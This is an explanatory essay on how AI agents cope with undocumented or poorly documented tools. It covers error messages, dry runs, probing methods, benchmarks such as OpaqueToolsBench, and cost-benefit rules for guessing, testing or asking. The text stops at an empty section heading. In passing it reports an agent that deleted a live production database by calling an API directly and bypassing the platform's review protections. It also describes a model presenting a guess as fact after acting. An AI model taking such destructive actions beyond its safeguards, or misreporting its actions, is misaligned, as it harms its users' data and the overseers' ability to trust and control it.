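Railway changed the API within days. According to its *Changelog #0288* (2026), deletions through the API now also take effect after 48 hours, which limits the damage from a wrong guess. Other interface changes can reveal a wrong guess before it does any damage.

The simplest fix is to reject unknown parameters. If the server answers `notify=false` with an error, the model at least learns that it can't suppress Maria's email. The gain may be modest, since Xiong, Huang and colleagues found invented parameter names in under 4% of cases, but some of these rare cases are dangerous. To test an archive request safely, a model might call `archive_user(id="u_4821", hard=false, dry_run=true)`. If the tool has no `dry_run` parameter and the server ignores unknown ones, the call archives the account.

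The wording of an error also matters. If the error is just "Invalid request", a model may delete `notify` and try again, which sends the email. A better message would be: "Unknown parameter `notify`. This tool always emails the user. Nothing has changed." This corrects the belief behind the parameter and makes clear that the server didn't carry out half the request. The best evidence for detailed errors comes from programming, where compiler messages raised Claude Opus 4.8's share of working Rust programs from 43% to 85%. Compiler messages are unusually precise, so detailed errors from an ordinary web service may help less. Some agents also ignore corrections, like the one that kept writing `click` after the shop's instruction to use `press`.

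If a tool offers a dry run, it reports what a call would do without doing it. For Maria's account, it might return "would block log-in today and delete all data in 90 days". The report has to come from the code that does the real work, because a separately written one can go out of date. Railway's website has a similar feature that collects changes to a project and displays them for review before they take effect. Abdelwahab describes it as one of the protections that the PocketOS agent bypassed by using the API directly, but gives no figures on how many mistakes it prevents.

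A tool can also return the state that results from a call. Instead of "ok", `archive_user` could return the account's new status and its deletion date, and the model would read both before writing to the office manager. The design study offers some support for this, but its measurements helped little until the models had to look at them before finishing. Putting the state in the response to the call makes it hard to skip.

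After Railway changed its API to delay volume deletion by 48 hours, a customer deleted an unused volume, received `{"volumeDelete": true}` and found the volume still there. The customer concluded that the command didn't work, tried four other ways of deleting the volume and then reported a bug, in meirelon's *Detached volumes can't be deleted*. The first attempt had succeeded, and the volume was due to be removed when the 48 hours ended. The customer suggested that the message should read "queued for deletion — retained for 48h", which would have ended the search at once. The customer was apparently a person who worked carefully and checked each result, but who still wrongly assumed that "true" meant immediate deletion.

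Narrower access can also turn a silent failure into an error. Abdelwahab notes that Railway's project tokens can be limited to one environment. If the agent had found a token that worked only in staging, the server should have refused to delete a production volume, and that error would have been the first sign that the agent had misidentified the volume.

Crane's main demand was that any destructive action require confirmation that an agent can't complete by itself, such as an approval by text message or email. A parameter such as `confirm=true` isn't enough, because a model that treats a deletion as harmless will set it. Human approvers also need to see the consequences. "Delete the live database of PocketOS, including its backups?" is harder to approve by mistake than "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?" Neither Crane nor Railway gives evidence on how often confirmation stops a wrong deletion, and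 people who have to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests.

A delay doesn't require anyone to be paying attention when the call is made, but somebody has to find out what happened before the delay ends. Railway emails the customer a link to restore the volume. Maria's employer had a much longer delay of ninety days, but its system didn't notify anyone.

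## Learning what a tool does by trying it

If neither the documentation nor the response explains what a tool does, a model can *probe* it, which means calling the tool or inspecting its effects to learn how it behaves before relying on it. With `archive_user`, for example, a model could create two test accounts, archive one with `hard=false` and the other with `hard=true`, and compare their records. If the system displays a deletion date, the model can find the answer in a minute.

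Probing works very well for simple, undocumented functions but less well for tools that vary in quality. A model that misreads its experiments may also write the mistake into its notes.

### Choosing a call that separates the guesses

Probing has five steps:

1. List the rival explanations of what the tool does.
2. Choose a call for which they predict different results.
3. Make the call and observe the result.
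4. Drop the explanations that the result contradicts, and think of new ones if none survive.
5. Write down the finding, along with the calls behind it and what remains untested.

Suppose an agent finds an undocumented tool, `function_1(arg_1)`, which takes a staff ID and returns true or false. The agent thinks of four things it might check, and it knows enough about three colleagues to predict the answers:

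| What `function_1` might check | Omar | Ruth | Lena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person can log in | true | true | true |
| Whether the person is an administrator | true | false | true |
| Whether the person has unpaid expenses | false | true | true |
| Whether the person is on leave | false | false | true |

Calling the tool with Lena's ID would not help the agent choose between the four explanations, because they all predict the same answer. For Omar's ID, two predict true and two predict false. The tool returns true, which leaves the log-in and administrator explanations. These two differ on Ruth, and the tool returns false for her, so it checks for administrators. The agent records that the tool returns true for administrators, that it returned true for Omar and false for Ruth, and that it has not been tested on people who have left.

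If a tool returns only true or false, *n* calls can distinguish at most 2ⁿ explanations of what it does, so telling four explanations apart takes at least two calls. One call may be enough if the tool returns a number or a whole record.

In *LLMs in the Imaginarium* (2024), a model tried each new API and recorded its successes and failures. Agents often do this when given time for it. *Studying Without a Syllabus* (2026) let agents study an environment before the tasks began, and counted the sessions in which they made calls purely to learn the interface and recorded the lesson. They did so in 152 of 166 sessions on one benchmark and in none of six on another. Agents don't necessarily choose their calls well. Those that Toh and colleagues tested searched widely even when their own notes pointed to the next call.

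### Three kinds of undocumented tool

OpaqueToolsBench, which Hallinan and colleagues released in February 2026, tests whether agents can learn about tools in this way. It has three environments.

The first, BFCL-Opaque, has 150 simple tasks, such as fetching the weather or computing an area. It comes from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a popular test of tool use. Each task has two to four tools, which the researchers renamed `function_1`, `function_2` and so on. They then removed most of the documentation, at three levels. Applied to `archive_user`, the levels would look like this:

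| Level | What the model sees |
|---|---|
| Names only | `function_1` |
| Names and descriptions | `function_1`, "Archives a user" |
| Names and parameter names | `function_1(id, hard)` |

In the second environment, the agent plays chess by choosing a tool at each turn, and the tool picks the move. All the tools look the same from outside. One set has four specialists, for the opening, middlegame, endgame and late endgame. Each plays at 2400 Elo (master level on the standard chess rating scale) in its own phase and makes random legal moves in the others. Another set has three tools that play at 1200, 1800 and 2400 Elo throughout, so the 2400 tool is always the best choice.

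The third environment has hard research questions and nine anonymous search tools, each covering a different part of a document collection. In one version, a tenth tool searches the whole collection.

At the second level of BFCL-Opaque, where the models had descriptions but no information about parameters, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini both scored zero. They kept calling the tools without any arguments. The first such call was reasonable, since an empty parameter list normally means that a tool takes no parameters, but it was unreasonable to repeat the call after it had failed.

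### Learning from attempts at the task

Hallinan and colleagues propose a method called ToolObserver, in which the agent attempts real tasks and a second model, the editor, improves the documentation by reading what happened. For tools that the agent meets for the first time in a task, it runs online:

1. The agent attempts the task with whatever documentation there is. Its instructions are to guess what an unfamiliar tool does and try it.
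2. The editor reads the request, the calls and the results, and rewrites the descriptions of the tools that the agent called.
3. The agent tries again with the new descriptions. The loop ends when the editor has nothing to change, or after ten rounds.

The editor doesn't see the correct answer. If many tasks share the same tools, as in chess and search, ToolObserver runs offline, before the test:

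1. The agent works through a set of training tasks, 200 for chess and 83 for search.
2. The editor reads the records in batches of ten, this time with the correct answers or a score, and drafts new descriptions for each batch.
3. The editor merges the drafts. It keeps patterns that appear in several batches and drops those that appear in only one or two.
4. The agent repeats the training tasks with the merged descriptions, for up to three rounds, and then uses the final version on the test.

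### Testing each tool separately

Two earlier methods also rewrite documentation after trying the tools, but they test one tool at a time on requests that a model makes up. *PLAY2PROMPT* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) starts with the call, which guarantees that every example contains one that runs. A model tries different arguments, learning from the errors, until it has some calls that work. For each call, it then writes a request that the call would answer, preferring requests that another model gets wrong with the old documentation. Finally, it rewrites the documentation several times and keeps the version that gives the best results on these requests.

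In one case, the documentation listed two required parameters, `start_date` and `end_date`, but the tool's actual parameters were `from` and `to`, and both were optional. Through trial and error, Play2Prompt found calls that worked without dates, and it eventually discovered the right names. Play2Prompt raised scores most where documentation was poor. When the researchers deleted about half of the parameter descriptions in BFCL, GPT-3.5's average fell from 87.0% to 77.8%, and Play2Prompt raised it to 87.3%.

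DRAFT, the method of Qu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *From Exploration to Mastery*, divides the work among three roles. An explorer invents a request and calls the tool, an analyser compares the result with the documentation and suggests changes, and a rewriter makes them and proposes what to explore next. The explorer has to discard any request that is too similar to an earlier one, so that it doesn't test the same thing repeatedly. The process stops when two successive versions are nearly the same, according to this measure:

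Δ = (cosine similarity + BLEU) / 2

Cosine similarity compares the meanings of the two versions, and BLEU measures how many short runs of words they share. DRAFT stops when Δ is above 0.75, or after five rounds.

DRAFT worked better when it could stop early. On tasks with a film database, GPT-4o made the right sequence of calls 71% of the time with the original documentation, 88% with DRAFT's, and 80% when DRAFT always ran for five rounds. The extra rewriting therefore lost about half of the gain. Qu and colleagues suggest that later rounds add redundant information. DRAFT's largest improvement, from 28% to 70% on tasks with Spotify's tools, is less impressive because an agent that could back up after a failed call reached 65% with the original documentation.

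Testing tools separately misses how they depend on one another. Fang and colleagues concede that Play2Prompt can't find working calls for a tool that needs a long identifier or a log-in token from another tool. Even Maria Silva's short ID, `u_4821`, is one of 10,000 four-digit codes, so a model that tested `archive_user` by itself would probably see only errors. An agent working on a real task would look up the ID first.

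### What the agents learned

Given only names, GPT-5 completed 80% of the BFCL-Opaque tasks with ToolObserver and 44% with Play2Prompt. Given descriptions but no parameter information, GPT-5's score rose from zero to 86% with ToolObserver, compared with 95% with perfect documentation. Calling a Python function without its arguments usually produces an error that names them, so the failed calls may have supplied much of the missing parameter information.

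ToolObserver also used fewer tokens for exploration. When only the tools' names were given, Play2Prompt used about 1.7 million tokens on exploration, 7.5 times as many as ToolObserver, because it tested hundreds of tools that the agent never needed. With more documentation, the ratio fell to as little as 3.5. These figures cover only the online mode.

The comparison favours ToolObserver in one respect, because in online mode it practises on the same task that the researchers then grade, while Play2Prompt prepares without seeing the task. Some of the difference may come from having several attempts. GPT-5 averaged 3.4 rounds at the hardest level. Repeated attempts are fine when a tool looks up the weather, but they would be a problem when it sends invoices.

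Samaya AI's *When Tool Documentation Falls Short*, a summary by the company where Hallinan did the work as an intern, gives an average improvement of 18.6% over other methods. The gains were much smaller in chess and search. The table shows how often the agent chose the best chess tool and how often it answered the search questions correctly, in percent:

| Task | Model | No learning | Play2Prompt | ToolObserver | Perfect documentation |
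|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, four specialists | GPT-5 | 23.5 | 35.8 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Chess, four specialists | GPT-5 mini | 24.9 | 19.5 | 32.1 | 52.8 |
| Chess, three strengths | GPT-5 | 24.9 | 0.25 | 29.1 | 100 |
| Chess, three strengths | GPT-5 mini | 25.7 | 22.7 | 28.4 | 100 |
| Search, nine tools | GPT-5 | 18.1 | 17.9 | 21.9 | 22.5 |
| Search, nine tools | GPT-5 mini | 3.1 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 9.7 |
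| Search, ten tools | GPT-5 | 21.8 | 15.8 | 22.1 | 27.8 |
| Search, ten tools | GPT-5 mini | 9.7 | 5.6 | 12.8 | 12.6 |

GPT-5 got nearly all the benefit of perfect documentation when it had nine search tools. With ten, it gained 0.3 points, or about two of the 747 questions. That is 5% of the gap to perfect documentation, although Hallinan and colleagues call it a significant portion.

After studying 200 positions, GPT-5 chose the strongest of three chess tools only 29.1% of the time, less than the 33% expected from choosing at random. Its play still improved from 1572 to 1756 Elo, perhaps because it used the middle tool more and the weakest one less.

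### When the notes are wrong

Errors in the learned descriptions explain much of this. Hallinan and colleagues print these descriptions next to the true ones, and several are wrong. The opening specialist makes random moves in endgames, but ToolObserver's description recommends it for simplified positions, "especially endgames". The 1200 Elo tool, the weakest, is described as "best when you want a decisive, forcing solution", and the 2400 Elo tool as best for "stabilization and neutralization". An agent that followed these descriptions would use the weakest tool to attack and the strongest to defend, when it should always use the strongest.

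The editor's instructions may have contributed. They required descriptions that explained when to use each tool and compared it with the others, but the final versions could not name another tool. That makes it hard to write "this one is always better". Chess is also noisy because a weak player sometimes finds a good move, so ten training games can easily suggest a pattern that isn't there.

Play2Prompt's chess descriptions had the opposite fault. They explained the input and output formats in detail, which can be learned from a few isolated calls, but hardly distinguished the tools from one another. The description of the 1800 Elo tool happened to be the most specific about how well it played, and GPT-5 chose that tool almost every time, which is why Play2Prompt's score in the table is 0.25%.

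The researchers also measured how close in meaning the learned descriptions were to the true ones, on a scale where 1 means identical. On BFCL-Opaque with names only, ToolObserver scored 0.44 with GPT-5 as the agent and 0.58 with GPT-5 mini, and Play2Prompt scored 0.51. When the models started with the true descriptions and learned only the parameters, ToolObserver scored 0.78. A higher score did not always mean a more useful description, since GPT-5's descriptions scored lower than Play2Prompt's but led to almost twice as many completed tasks.

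A wrong description can also prevent its own correction. Imagine a search tool that works 80% of the time. An agent tries it once, the call fails, and the agent writes "unreliable, use another tool". It then stops calling the tool, so it never sees the successes that would prove the note wrong. The chance of this is 20% after one trial, but if the agent waits for three trials, the chance that all three fail is:

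0.2³ = 0.008

Undeserved praise for a tool is easier to correct than an undeserved warning, because the agent keeps using the tool and sees it fail. Agents should therefore be especially slow to write warnings. It would also help to record how many trials each note is based on, so that a later reader can see when "unreliable" is based on a single call.

### Keeping the responses themselves

Another way to avoid bad notes is to keep what the tool returned and let the model read it when needed. In *Lightweight Tool Probing* (Mao, Wen and colleagues, 2026), a model explores a set of tools in 80 short sessions before any task, in a sandbox that resets each time. Software stores each call with its raw response. At each step of a task, the software puts as many as three relevant responses in the prompt, with a warning that the values come from the sandbox.

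These tools had ordinary documentation, so the model was mainly learning what the results looked like. On 800 multi-turn BFCL tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score rose from 41.75% to 49.75%, using 9% more tokens than it did without help. Play2Prompt reached 46.1% and used 2.3 times as many tokens as the unaided model. The extra text turned 121 failures into successes, but also 58 successes into failures.

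The improvement came from seeing the responses. When the researchers showed the model the stored calls without their responses, it did no better than when it was shown nothing. Faithful summaries of the responses worked as well as the raw text. Short notes written during the exploration did not work as well, and they lowered the score of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by 7.3 points.

Two findings count against elaborate probing. When the model called functions at random, without goals, it still got 83% of the benefit. EasyTool, which only rewrites the documentation and never calls a tool, reached 48.4%, close enough to 49.75% that the difference could be due to chance, though it used about twice as many tokens. If the documentation is decent, rewriting it more clearly may help about as much as experimenting with the tools. EasyTool can't work without documentation, and it scored zero on BFCL-Opaque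 when given only names.

Training can also teach a model to probe tools. *Teaching LLMs to Learn Tool Trialing and Execution through Environment Interaction* (2026) trains models on examples in which a stronger model makes trial calls and corrects itself before starting the task.

### Learning from someone else's calls

An agent can sometimes avoid experiments by studying calls that others have already made. Patel and colleagues took records of successful work by agents that had full documentation, and gave them to agents that had none. In simulated conversations with retail customers, GPT-4o completed these shares of tasks, with five demonstrations for each function:

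| What GPT-4o had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| The original documentation | 86% |
| Documentation written from demonstrations, plus example calls | 58% |
| The demonstrations themselves | 55% |
| Documentation written from demonstrations | 28% |

Rewriting the demonstrations as prose removed about half of their benefit, and adding the example calls restored it. Demonstrations worked better than the original documentation on a set of office tasks, but Patel and colleagues point out that the test tasks closely resembled the demonstrated ones.

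More demonstrations sometimes made the documentation worse. Two optional parameters, `time_min` and `time_max`, appeared so often in the examples that the model writing the documentation described them as required. Agents then filled them in, often in the wrong format.

The researchers also let agents practise and had a model write guidelines from their experiences. In the retail test, every order number must start with a `#`. If an agent leaves it out, it gets the error "Order not found", which suggests that the number is wrong rather than its format. The model that judged the practice runs marked some correct calls as mistakes because they included the `#`, and in two trials the guidelines included an instruction to remove it. When the researchers added a sentence with the correct rule, the success rate rose from 10% to 49%. A more precise error message might have achieved the same without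 any guidelines.

Demonstrations are safe to learn from because nobody has to make a new call. But they cover only what the expert did. If the staff at Maria Silva's company have always archived people with `hard=false`, a thousand records of their work won't show what `hard=true` does.

### What trying a tool can't reveal

The two calls to `function_1` were harmless because the tool only looked things up, but the agent didn't know that when it made them. If the tool had instead deleted accounts and returned true to confirm, it would have returned true for both Omar and Ruth. The agent would have deleted two colleagues' accounts and concluded that the tool checks whether people can log in. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) includes an instruction for agents not to assume how an action behaves but to "execute it and observe the actual result", and to keep track of which actions are irreversible.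 This is good advice in a simulation, but on a live system the agent would learn that an action is irreversible only after taking it. If a throwaway account or a test copy of the system is available, the agent can use it to experiment safely.

Some of a tool's effects don't appear in its response. If `archive_user` emails the person, an agent that reads only the response will not find out. Samaya AI gives examples from finance, such as a search tool that silently leaves out relevant passages and a price feed that appears live but is an hour old. Calling the price feed repeatedly would not expose the delay, because each result looks like a normal price. The agent needs something to compare the results with, such as a second source or a document it knows the search should return.

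Delayed and rare behaviour is also easy to miss. A test account archived today will still exist tomorrow, and for the next 89 days. If a tool misbehaves in a share *p* of calls, chosen at random, the probability that *n* probes all look normal is:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault affects one call in a hundred, 20 probes will miss it 82% of the time, and it takes 299 probes to bring that chance below 5%. If the fault occurs only under a particular condition, such as a customer having two accounts, even thousands of probes may never trigger it. If the agent has access to the code, reading it is often a better way to find such cases.

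A test copy may not behave like the real system. It may have email switched off, hold only a few records, or run last month's version of the software. Mao and colleagues found that differences in identifiers do little harm. When they renamed every identifier in the stored responses, Qwen3-8B's score changed by half a point, evidently because it was learning the form of the results and getting the actual values from the live task. Changes in a tool's behaviour, however, require new probes. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was also working in a test environment, which protects the real data only if every call stays inside it.

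## Deciding whether to guess, test or ask

Whether to guess, test or ask depends on how likely the guess is to be wrong, how much harm a wrong guess would do, and how much time it would take to find out. Most guesses from names are right, and even a safe test takes time. Asking a person takes that person's time as well.

### Guessing and testing

Let *p* be the probability that a tool does what its name suggests. Calling it is worth 1 if it does and −*L* if it doesn't, and doing nothing is worth 0. A test costs *c* and settles the matter, and after a bad result the agent makes no call. The expected values are:

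guess: *p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

test: *p* − *c*

So testing beats guessing when *c* < (1 − *p*)*L*, that is, when the test costs less than the average loss it prevents. (It must also cost less than *p*, or the agent would do better to leave the tool alone.) With *p* = 0.95 and *c* = 0.1:

| Loss from a wrong call, *L* | Value of guessing | Value of testing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.85 | guess |
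| 2 | 0.85 | 0.85 | either |
| 20 | −0.05 | 0.85 | test |

In the last row, the guess is right 19 times out of 20 but still does more harm than good. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) uses the same payoffs and shows that, in general, a guess beats doing nothing only if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), or about 0.952 for a loss of 20.

Few real tests are decisive. Suppose a test wrongly passes a share *m* of the tools that don't do what their names suggest. Testing then beats guessing when *c* < (1 − *p*)(1 − *m*)*L*. If the test misses half of these tools and *L* is 20, testing is worth 0.45 − *c*. Doing nothing is worth 0, so even this poor test is worth running if *c* is below 0.45, and clearly so if *c* is 0.1. But for a delayed fault that the system doesn't display, such as deletion after ninety days, *m* is 1 and testing has no benefit, however small *c* is.

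The formula also assumes that the test does no damage. If an agent tries `archive_user` on Maria Silva's real account to see what happens, it risks losing the account just as it would by guessing, so *c* should include that possible loss.

### What a question is worth

A question costs *k* in a person's time and gets a useful answer with probability *u*. Let *F* be the value of the best option without asking, which is also what the agent falls back on if no useful answer comes. A useful answer does the same job as a decisive test, so asking is worth:

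*up* + (1 − *u*)*F* − *k*

This is better than *F* when *k* < *u*(*p* − *F*). Suppose that a question costs 0.3, three times as much as a test, and gets a useful answer 70% of the time:

| Situation, with *p* = 0.95 | Best option without asking | Most a question may cost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 1 | guess, 0.90 | 0.035 | guess |
| *L* = 20, safe test available | test, 0.85 | 0.07 | test |
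| *L* = 20, no safe test | do nothing, 0 | 0.665 | ask |

Asking makes the most sense when a mistake would be serious and the agent has no safe way to find out what the tool does. A person can also be more useful than a test, for instance by suggesting a better tool.

The value of *u* depends heavily on whom the agent asks. The office manager knows whether Maria may return, but probably doesn't know what `hard` does. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) states formally that an answer has no positive information value if it doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options. A question about `hard` should therefore go to whoever runs the system.

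In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), the model outputs two numbers at each step, its confidence in the next action and its uncertainty about the request. If its uncertainty about the request is above a threshold, the agent asks the user. In a household simulation where half of the tasks lacked a necessary detail, this method's F1 score, which combines asking when needed and not asking otherwise, was on average 73% higher than with a single confidence number. But the office manager's request about Maria is clear. The uncertainty is about the tool, so it would affect only the model's confidence in the next action, which doesn't trigger a question.

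Many agents ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed level. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Value of Information* that this rule ignores the stakes. Their agent lists possible questions, estimates how likely each answer is, and calculates how much hearing the answer would improve its final choice on average. It asks the best question only if that gain outweighs the burden on the user. One of their tests mixed a guessing game about animals, where a right answer was worth 1, with medical diagnoses worth 10. A 90% threshold treats both alike, although a doubtful diagnosis deserves more questions. Across four kinds of task and various levels of burden per question, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. However, the researchers supplied the values of right answers, while an agent facing `archive_user` would also have to estimate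 *L*.

### Calibrate-Then-Act

In principle, then, the choice is a short calculation. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested whether a model can do it. The model's main difficulty was that it lacked the probabilities, not that it couldn't do the arithmetic.

They started with a simplified version of Pandora's box, a classic problem in economics. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1. At each turn, the player either opens a box to check it or commits to one and ends the game. Every check multiplies the eventual prize by a discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.8 the prize is worth 0.8 after one check and 0.64 after two. The model, Qwen3-8B, played 100 games with three boxes. In some conditions the prompt gave the probability that each box held the prize, and in some the model could reason before acting:

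| Condition | Games played optimally | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| No probabilities, no reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| No probabilities, reasoning | 23% | 0.476 |
| Probabilities, no reasoning | 20% | 0.436 |
| Probabilities and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| Perfect play | 100% | 0.649 |

The comparison in the first two rows is a little unfair, because a player who doesn't know the probabilities can match a perfect player only by luck. In one published transcript, a model that didn't have the probabilities sensibly assumed each box had a one-in-three chance and calculated from there. The jump from 20% to 94% is better evidence, since the model had the probabilities in both conditions but was allowed to work with them in only one.

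The second task resembles guessing from an identifier. The agent has to answer a question about a data file, such as the average salary, without knowing the file's format. The columns may be separated by commas, semicolons or tabs, the text may be in double or single quotation marks, and there may be an extra line at the top to skip. The filename gives a hint. A name containing `_eu`, for example, makes semicolons likely, as in many European spreadsheets. The agent can run a test that reveals one of the three settings, run code that tries to read the file, or answer. If it made *U* tests and *C* attempts at running code, its reward for a correct answer is:

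*R* = *d*ᵤᵁ × *d*꜀ᶜ

Here *d*ᵤ and *d*꜀ are the discounts for a test and a code run. A wrong answer earns nothing.

Take one of the paper's examples, the file `must_eu.csv`. The estimated probabilities were 0.85 for semicolons, 0.589 for double quotation marks and 0.607 for no extra line. A test multiplied the reward by 0.77 and a code run by 0.3515, as much as four tests. Assume that the agent notices a failed run, tests whatever it hasn't yet tested and runs the code again. Three plans then have these expected rewards:

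| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Guess all three settings | 0.146 |
| Test all three | 0.160 |
| Test the quotation marks and the extra line, guess the semicolon | 0.186 |

The best plan is to test the doubtful settings and guess the likely one. The trained model in the paper's transcript reasoned at length about these probabilities and tradeoffs, then tested the separator and the quotation marks, one of which was the setting it could have guessed most safely.

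To get the probabilities, Ding and colleagues trained a small separate model to predict the format from the filename, using 1,400 example files. It was right 67% of the time, about as well as anyone could do, because the researchers had drawn the formats partly at random. The software put these estimates, known as a prior, into the agent's prompt. The researchers also trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on the discounted reward, with and without the prior. These are the averages for 300 new tasks at four ratios of costs:

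| Method | Tests | Code runs | Correct answers | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 2.67 | 1.42 | 95.8% | 0.229 |
| Prompt with prior | 2.51 | 1.41 | 94.5% | 0.240 |
| Reinforcement learning | 2.13 | 1.39 | 99.7% | 0.259 |
| Reinforcement learning with prior | 1.98 | 1.46 | 99.1% | 0.268 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the reward, but the trained model had a fixed habit of never running code before testing, even when the penalty for running code was small. The untrained model without a prior did the same. The trained model had seen the same example files as the small predictor, so it could have learned what the filenames implied. With the prior in its prompt, the trained model changed its approach as the penalties changed.

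The benefit was modest, at 3.5% more reward than ordinary training. It was statistically clear when the penalty for running code was half the penalty for a test or equal to it, and absent when the code penalty was two or four times as large. A simple rule that used the prior and always ran code first did about as well as the trained model at three of the four penalty ratios, and clearly worse only when the code penalty was highest. The trained model's advantage was that no alternative significantly beat it at any ratio.

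The quality of the prior mattered too. When the researchers corrupted 40% of the predictions, the reward fell to 0.251, below the 0.259 that ordinary training reached without any prior. An uninformative prior also gave 0.251, and a prior that was 95% sure of wrong settings gave 0.203. Ding and colleagues emphasise that this decline is gradual, but a mediocre prior was still no better than none.

An unfamiliar tool may not have 1,400 examples to learn from. A company could still record how often its agents' assumptions about internal tools were right and put that rate in the prompt.

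### How far the threshold rule holds

In their main text, Ding and colleagues use a simple rule: commit to the likeliest box if the belief in it is greater than γ, and otherwise check that box. The rule is exact for two boxes. Let *q* be the belief in the likelier one. Committing to it is worth *q*. Checking it is worth γ, because the check always reveals where the prize is. If the box is empty, the prize is in the other one.

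With more boxes, an empty one may leave the player unsure. If *V* is the value of playing on from there, checking is worth:

γ(*q* + (1 − *q*)*V*)

This can't be more than γ, so a belief above γ is always enough to commit. But a belief below γ doesn't always mean that the player should check. Suppose the beliefs are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and γ is 0.6. The rule says to check, since 0.5 is below 0.6. If the first box is empty, the beliefs in the other two become 0.6 and 0.4, so *V* is 0.6, and checking is worth:

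0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.48

Committing immediately is worth 0.5, while starting with one of the other boxes is worth 0.48 or 0.42, depending on the box. The algorithm and proof in the paper's appendix use the full comparison, so the algorithm would correctly commit. The researchers scored the models against that algorithm, so the slip in the main text doesn't affect their results.

A test that only narrows the possibilities is worth less than one that settles the question. Five readings of "archive" and four of `hard` make twenty combinations, which is much closer to the case with twenty boxes than the one with two. Mistakes are also more serious with real tools, because a wrong call to `archive_user` can destroy something, while committing to the wrong box just earns nothing.

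### How well models know when they are right

All of these rules depend on a good estimate of *p*. If the penalty is 5 for a wrong call and 0.1 for a test, a model that estimates *p* at 0.99 will guess, because the expected loss by that estimate is only 0.05. If such guesses are actually right 80% of the time, guessing is worth −0.2 on average, and testing would have been worth 0.7.

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 90% of the times it is 90% sure. But Subramani and colleagues point out that a system which reports 70% for every call is perfectly calibrated if 70% of its calls are right, even though its confidence can't help decide which calls to stop. The usual measure of how well confidence separates right calls from wrong ones is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right call gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong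 one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

Subramani and colleagues tested three small Llama 3 models on requests for 50 tools. They measured confidence by multiplying the probabilities the model gave to the tokens of its call, and let a call run only if this confidence exceeded *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 9, which sets the threshold at 0.9, the models lost an average of between 0.32 and 1.53 per request, whereas never calling a tool would have scored zero. The researchers' own estimator, which also uses how the answer develops through the model's layers, turned these losses into gains of at most 0.024 per request.

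Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, found token probabilities more useful on BFCL tasks, with an AUROC of 0.76 across eight small models. Withholding the least certain 30% of calls raised accuracy from 79% to 86% on the hardest tasks. Asking a model for several answers and measuring how much they disagreed was no better, because the answers were usually nearly identical. This suggests that agreement between answers is a poor test of guesses from names. A model that assumes "archive" is reversible in all ten answers will look certain, but the agreement shows only that it strongly expects this.

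The confidence a model states in words tends to be too high. On questions from a trivia benchmark, Ding and colleagues found an average gap of 62 percentage points between Qwen3-8B's stated confidence and its accuracy. A correction fitted to past results cut the gap to 3 points. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. On command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), predicted success was 13 points too high for GLM-5.2, a large recent model, and 38 points too high for the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B.

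The kind of tool also affects a model's confidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined questions that a small Qwen model got wrong with and without tools. On one question set, its average confidence in these wrong answers rose from 0.88 to 0.95 with training in web search. On competition mathematics, it fell from 0.97 to 0.87 with a code interpreter. The researchers attribute this to searches almost always returning something that looks relevant, while code can visibly fail. By that reasoning, a tool that answers "ok" to everything should encourage overconfidence. Stated confidence was also a weaker guide in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps where failed runs look clean. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) reports that it had an average AUROC of 0.72 there, while an estimate based on similar past cases reached 0.86.

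Training can improve calibration. Xuan and colleagues rewarded correct answers and penalised confident wrong ones, which reduced calibration error by up to 68%. Getting reliable confidence scores early in a task is harder. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models state their confidence at every step of long research tasks. Halfway through, the stated confidence predicted the outcome with an AUROC of at most 0.60, compared with 0.85 at the end. The agents often changed direction, so an early doubt might concern a path they later abandoned. A researcher can use a low score at the end to decide to start again, but that score comes too late to stop an agent from deleting an account earlier in the task.

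These studies measure whether a call or an answer was correct, mostly with tools whose purpose the model could read. They don't measure how sure a model is that an undocumented tool does what its name suggests, which is *p* in the calculation.

### What developers tell models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Under the first version, from May 2024, a model in a live conversation should ask if the request is noticeably unclear, but lean towards answering where it can. If no user is present, it should mostly follow its instructions without asking. The February 2025 version favours making a safe guess and stating the assumptions, and asking questions where appropriate.

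Anthropic's tool-use documentation has warned that a model asked only "What's the weather?" may ask for the location or guess one. One of its sample prompts tells the model to ask for a required parameter if it is missing and the model can't infer it, but not to ask about optional ones. This prevents pointless questions about page sizes. But if `hard` is optional, the rule also discourages the model from asking about the one parameter that determines whether Maria's account survives. Whether a parameter is required is a poor guide to how much harm a wrong value would do. Another sample prompt, for Claude 4 models, tells the model to infer the most useful action and use tools to discover missing details, so it tests before it asks.

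Both companies deal mainly with details that the user left out. Stating assumptions can also help with undocumented tools, if the model does so before the call. If it says "I'm assuming that archiving is reversible" before archiving an account, the office manager has a chance to object. If it says afterward "I have archived the account, which is reversible", it is presenting the same guess as a fact.

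### The case against asking too often

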